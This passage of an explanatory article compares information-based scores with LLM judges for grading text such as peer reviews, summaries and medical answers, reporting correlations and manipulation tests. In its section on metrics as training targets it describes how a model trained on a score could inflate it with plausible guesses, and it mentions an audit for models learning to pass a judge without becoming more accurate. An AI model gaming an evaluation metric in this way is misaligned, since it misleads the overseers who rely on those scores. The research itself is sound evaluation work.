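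The paper's description of its data is inconsistent too. It describes the critic as deciding whether two responses came from the same writer, and lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and other models as writers. But the data came from Robertson and Koyejo's experiment, in which the critic judged whether two answers shared a source, and GPT-4o-mini wrote almost all the answers.

A partial set of scores can at best reproduce the results of the full set. For the ICLR reviews, the ranking from 33% of the scores correlated at 0.950 with the fuller ranking but separated faithful from problematic reviewers with an AUC of only 0.646.

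## Seven datasets comparing information scores with direct judging

Robertson and Koyejo tested TVD-MI's resistance to manipulation on one dataset, with a small model from 2024 as both critic and judge. In *Scoring Rules!* (August 2026), Xu, Lu and colleagues made a broader comparison, using seven datasets, 12 ways of estimating shared information and four LLM judges. Every method compared the text to be scored (the candidate) with another text written for the same task (the reference).

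### Agreement with people and resistance to gaming

Xu, Lu and colleagues call a metric statistically aligned if its scores correlate with human ratings of ordinary answers. They call it strategically aligned if a writer can't raise the score without adding relevant information. Such a metric should also give a lower score when a change removes information.

A metric can have the first property without the second. If longer answers in a dataset usually contain more facts, a metric that only counts words will correlate with human ratings. But once writers know about the metric, they can raise their scores with filler, and the correlation disappears.

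### Four design choices

Many information scores rely on a ratio, r(x, y), which is how much more often candidate x and reference y occur together than they would by chance. If r is 8, the pair is eight times as common among texts about the same source as among texts about independent sources. Xu, Lu and colleagues describe each score by four choices:

- **Information measure:** Shannon information or total variation.
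- **Estimator:** a direct method estimates r itself, while a variational method uses a critic that tries to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. For total variation, the critic only has to decide whether r is above or below 1.
- **Unit of text:** tokens (words or pieces of words), single statements or the whole answer.
- **Source of predictions:** the probabilities that a language model assigns to tokens, or an LLM's replies to a question about the two texts.

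Token probabilities work only with tokens, and an LLM's replies work only with statements or whole answers. This leaves 12 combinations, three of which already existed.

| Metric | Information measure | Estimator | Unit of text | Source of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | Shannon | Direct | Token | Token probabilities |
| GPPM, judgment version | Shannon | Direct | Statement | LLM's ratings |
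| TVD-MI | Total variation | Variational | Whole answer | LLM's verdicts |
| New metric | Total variation | Variational | Statement | LLM's verdicts |

GPPM is the older of the two Shannon metrics. Lu, Xu and colleagues designed it in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) to reward reviewers whose reports help predict another reviewer's report. One version uses the log-probability that a language model gives the second report after reading the first. Another, the judgment version, needs no access to probabilities. An LLM splits the second report into separate judgments and rates each from −3 to 3 by how strongly the first report contradicts or supports it. The score is the sum of the ratings, so 3, 1 and −2 give 2.

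GEM comes from *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* by Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024). Its score is the gain in log-probability from reading the candidate:

GEM(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y)

If a language model gives the reference a log-probability of −300 without the candidate and −280 with it, the candidate's GEM score is 20. Another model first rewrites both texts in a standard style so that a similar tone doesn't count as shared information. On 180 student reviews, this rewriting raised GEM's correlation with an instructor's grades from 0.300 to 0.431.

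### Checking one statement at a time

The new metric breaks the reference into separate statements and asks an LLM whether the candidate supports each one. A supported statement counts as +½ and an unsupported one as −½, so the average for a reference is the share of its statements that the candidate supports, minus ½. The metric then does the same with references from unrelated tasks and subtracts the result:

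score = share of matched statements supported − share of unrelated statements supported

Suppose a reference review of a scientific paper makes four statements and the candidate review supports three of them. If the candidate also supports 5% of the statements in reviews of other papers, its score is 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. Generic remarks such as "the experiments could be more thorough" tend to support statements in both matched and unrelated references, so they add little to the score. In the experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each candidate against one matched reference and four unrelated ones.

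The metric doesn't check the candidate's own claims. A review that supported all four points and added ten invented criticisms would get the same score as one without them, unless the additions confused the LLM. None of the experiments tested this, because they removed, replaced or reversed content instead of adding false claims to an intact answer.

### What the guarantee says about estimates

Let ε be the largest gap between a metric's average score and the true shared information, for original and altered candidates alike. The limit of 2ε on what an uninformative change can gain follows in three steps:

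average score after the change
≤ true information after the change + ε
≤ true information before the change + ε
≤ average score before the change + 2ε

The first and last steps use the definition of ε, and the middle step uses the data-processing inequality. By the same reasoning, a change that destroys more than 2ε of information must lower the average score.

No one knows the value of ε, because measuring it would require the true information, which no one can calculate for free text. Good performance on ordinary answers isn't enough to determine ε either, because ε must also cover texts unlike anything the model has seen.

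A tighter argument applies to TVD-MI and the new metric, because their average scores can't exceed the true information, even for strange texts, provided the unrelated references are a random sample. An uninformative change can therefore raise the score only by as much as the metric underestimated the original answers. That gap may be large. Almost any detailed review identifies the paper it is about, so the true total variation is probably close to 1, and a metric that averages 0.70 could rise by almost 0.30. Because the theory allows increases this large, only experiments can show how well these metrics resist manipulation.

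### Agreement with human ratings

Four of the seven datasets have numerical human ratings of individual answers. The table shows rank correlations with those ratings for four information scores, two of the four judges, and BERTScore, an older metric that compares numerical representations of the words in two texts.

| Metric | Student reviews of homework | Student reviews of project proposals | SummEval | MedAESQA (medical answers) |
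|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 0.539 | 0.631 | 0.477 | 0.256 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 0.462 | 0.569 | 0.400 | 0.315 |
| GEM | 0.460 | 0.475 | 0.138 | 0.113 |
| New metric | 0.201 | 0.468 | 0.208 | 0.228 |
| GPPM, judgment version | 0.254 | 0.307 | 0.073 | 0.041 |
| TVD-MI | 0.286 | 0.042 | 0.140 | 0.110 |
| BERTScore | −0.133 | −0.063 | 0.252 | 0.166 |

A direct judge had the highest correlation on every dataset. Xu, Lu and colleagues call the new metric competitive. That is fair for the medical answers, where it beat GPT-4o-mini as a judge (0.208), but too generous for SummEval, where its correlation was less than half that of GPT-5-mini and also lower than BERTScore's.

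The design choices can't be judged separately. Total variation worked well with a critic, but when the researchers estimated it directly from an LLM's ratings of support, seven of the eight correlations were negative. The formula probably explains this. One version of the direct score is ½ × |1 − 1/r|, where r ranges from ⅛ to 8 depending on the rating. A candidate that strongly supports the matched reference has r = 8 and scores 0.44, while one that strongly contradicts it has r = ⅛ and scores 3.5. The formula measures how far a pair is from chance in either direction, so a contradiction can score higher than support.

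### Changes that add no information

To test resistance to manipulation, the researchers ran 30 tests across the datasets in which they added filler to the candidates, reworded them, or changed their tone or confidence. A metric failed if its average score rose significantly (p < 0.05). In another 37 tests, they removed or corrupted information, and a metric failed if its average score did not fall significantly. Of the information scores, they tested only the three with the best correlations in their groups, so there are no results for GPPM.

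| Metric | Failures when a change adds nothing (of 30) | Failures when a change removes information (of 37) |
|---|---|---|
| New metric | 0 | 3 |
| TVD-MI | 0 | 15 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 19 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 20 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 26 | 10 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 of the 30 tests as a judge but none when used to compute TVD-MI or the new metric. The difference must therefore come from the task the model was given and how the metric used its replies, not from the model's general ability.

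The four judges' combined failure rate varied widely with the type of change. They failed 7 of 28 tests with filler, 22 of 28 with rewording and 54 of 64 with a shift in tone or confidence. Filler is the clearest case of a change that should not raise a score, and the judges passed most of those tests.

If the scores are meant to measure only informativeness, every higher score for a reworded answer was a mistake. But SummEval's human raters score fluency and coherence as well as content, so they might also prefer a clearer version of the same summary. The study has no human ratings of the altered texts, so it can't show how often the judges' higher scores were wrong by that broader standard.

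Many of the increases were also small. Rewording the homework reviews raised the scores given by Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and GPT-5-mini by 0.09 to 0.14 standard deviations. GPT-4o-mini was much easier to influence, and a more favourable tone raised the scores it gave on the three peer-review datasets by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations.

GEM's failures conflict with its original tests, in which rewording didn't raise its scores for reviews submitted to the ICLR conference in 2023. On reviews from 2026, rewording raised the scores by 0.07 standard deviations. Xu, Lu and colleagues suggest this is because their rewording could also reorganise a review, which may have made it easier to match with the reference.

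### Answers with information removed

All three of the new metric's failures involved replacement answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written from limited material, such as only the opening of a news article. The same kind of replacement caused 16 of the judges' 24 failures. Sonnet scored the replacements 0.28 standard deviations higher than the originals on SummEval and 1.18 higher on the medical questions, but the information scores never rose significantly.

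The question-answering results are hard to interpret, though, because the limited material there was the question itself, which is all that many chatbots receive. A new answer from Claude Haiku 4.5 might be better than the original, in which case a higher score would be correct. Without these tests on the two question-answering datasets, the new metric fails once and Sonnet fails twice, so the new metric is only slightly better than the best judge at detecting lost information.

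TVD-MI scores fell sharply when a candidate was about the wrong subject, but often changed little when it lost detail. Swapping an ICLR review for one about another paper lowered the score by 9 standard deviations, while deleting every other sentence lowered it by only 0.2. A critic that reads whole answers can identify the source from a few specific details, so the remaining details make little difference.

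Severe shortening even raised TVD-MI's scores, by 0.19 standard deviations on SummEval and 0.34 on the medical answers. Shortening an answer can't add information about the source, so these increases must be estimation errors of the kind the 2ε bound allows. No judge failed a test with shortened answers or deleted sentences.

The new metric is more sensitive to detail because it counts how many statements the candidate supports, not because it estimates total variation more accurately. If half of a detailed review is enough to identify the paper, a perfect estimate would be close to 1 for both the full review and the half. The new metric gives them different scores because it falls short of the theoretical maximum, so the theory doesn't fully explain its success.

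### Passing because of noise

A metric that gave every text the same score would pass all 30 tests of uninformative changes but fail all 37 tests of lost information, so the two results have to be read together. TVD-MI failed none of the first set and 15 of the second, which suggests that it passed the first set partly because it responds weakly to many changes.

Noise has a similar effect, because a test that counts only significant increases will miss a real one if the scores vary enough. When the researchers added filler to the homework reviews, scores rose by 0.06 standard deviations for GEM (95% interval ±0.05), 0.05 for TVD-MI (±0.14) and 0.05 for the new metric (±0.06). The three increases were almost the same, but only GEM failed the test, because only its interval excluded zero.

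After rewording, TVD-MI's intervals typically extended about 0.13 either side, compared with about 0.07 for the new metric. The new metric's tests were therefore roughly as precise as those of the judges, and its results are good evidence that these particular changes don't raise its scores by much. TVD-MI's results are weaker evidence. In Robertson and Koyejo's own experiment, TVD-MI's raw scores rose under all four surface changes. However, that experiment changed both texts in each pair, whereas Xu, Lu and colleagues changed only the candidate.

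A fairer test would set a limit in advance, such as 0.1 standard deviations, and pass a metric only if the whole interval lay below it. A noisy metric would then need more data to pass. Xu, Lu and colleagues recommend repeating the LLM calls and using more unrelated references, which would also reduce the noise.

### Metrics as training targets

The researchers chose all the alterations in advance, and no writer saw its score and tried to raise it. Xu, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to maximise a metric might find other ways to raise it. The new metric does not check the candidate's own claims, so such a model could, for instance, raise its score by making many plausible guesses about what the reference contains.

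*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes an audit for judges that see no reference answer. A model writes answers, judges them and trains on the ones it prefers. The researchers use a hidden answer key, kept out of training, to track the judge's pass rate minus the share of correct answers. If this gap widens, the model is learning to pass the judge without becoming more accurate. Researchers could run the same audit on an information score.

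Some evidence suggests that training on an information score can help. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used a score much like GEM's, which rewards an answer for helping a separate model predict other models' answers. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that had been trained to deceive and trained it to prefer high-scoring answers. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. But the training used a fixed set of 120,000 answer pairs, so the model couldn't try new answers and learn which ones earned high scores they didn't deserve.

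### Dependence on references

Every method in the comparison, including the judges, needed a reference. In five of the seven datasets, the reference was a text treated as correct, such as an instructor's review. The other two, ICLR reviews and reviews of project proposals, used other reviewers' texts. The results are therefore more informative about comparing answers with a trusted reference than about evaluation without one.

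When the references come from peers, their content determines what the score rewards. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues warn that if GPT-4o wrote every reference review, GEM might unfairly rank GPT-4o first. They also found that several large models scored higher than human reviewers on GEM, but that the human reviewers came first when the score counted only information beyond the reviewed paper's abstract and the strengths and weaknesses its authors had stated. The models apparently gained much of their advantage by repeating what the authors said about their own work.

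A pooled answer from several models could replace human references. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses such an answer to weight each model's response in training. If the models share an error, the pooled answer is likely to contain it.

### How proper scoring rules differ

Despite the paper's title, its metrics are not proper scoring rules. A scoring rule grades a forecast after the truth is known, and it is proper if forecasters get their highest expected score by reporting what they believe. If q is the forecaster's belief and r is any other report, then:

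expected score of reporting q ≥ expected score of reporting r

Suppose a student thinks there is a 70% chance that a classmate's proof is correct. Under the logarithmic rule, the student's score is the log of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Given the student's beliefs, reporting 70% scores −0.61 on average and reporting 90% scores −0.76, so the honest report is better. If the score were the probability itself, the rule would not be proper, because reporting 70% would score 0.58 on average and reporting 100% would score 0.70.

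Information scores compare two texts and can be computed without knowing the truth. GPPM combines this idea with the logarithmic rule. A language model uses the candidate to forecast another reviewer's report, and the rule scores that forecast against the actual report. A reviewer then does best by being honest only if the other reviewer is also honest and the language model forecasts accurately, which Lu, Xu and colleagues call a strong assumption.

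*ElicitationGPT* (2024) builds proper scoring rules for text. For student reviews, a language model turns the instructor's reviews into a list of points and records whether a student agrees with each point, disagrees with it or doesn't mention it. The scoring rule treats an unmentioned point as a forecast of that point's usual frequency.

Suppose one point is "the base case is wrong", which is true of 20% of homework submissions. One of the rules gives these scores:

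| Student's review | Base case is wrong | Base case is right |
|---|---|---|
| Says it is wrong | 1 | 0.375 |
| Says it is right | 0 | 0.625 |
| Doesn't mention it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A student who always says "right" without checking scores 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5 on average. Always saying "wrong" also averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. Guessing therefore scores no higher than staying silent, while a student who checks and is always correct averages 0.7.

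A proper rule can still give too much weight to points that people consider minor. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* by Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) addresses this by choosing, from a family of proper rules, the one whose scores are closest to human scores. Although this is empirical tuning, it can't select a rule that rewards dishonest reports, as long as the language model reads the reviews correctly. The method requires a trusted text for each item. Xu, Lu and colleagues leave for future work the problem of fitting a score to human ratings without ground truth while keeping it resistant to manipulation.
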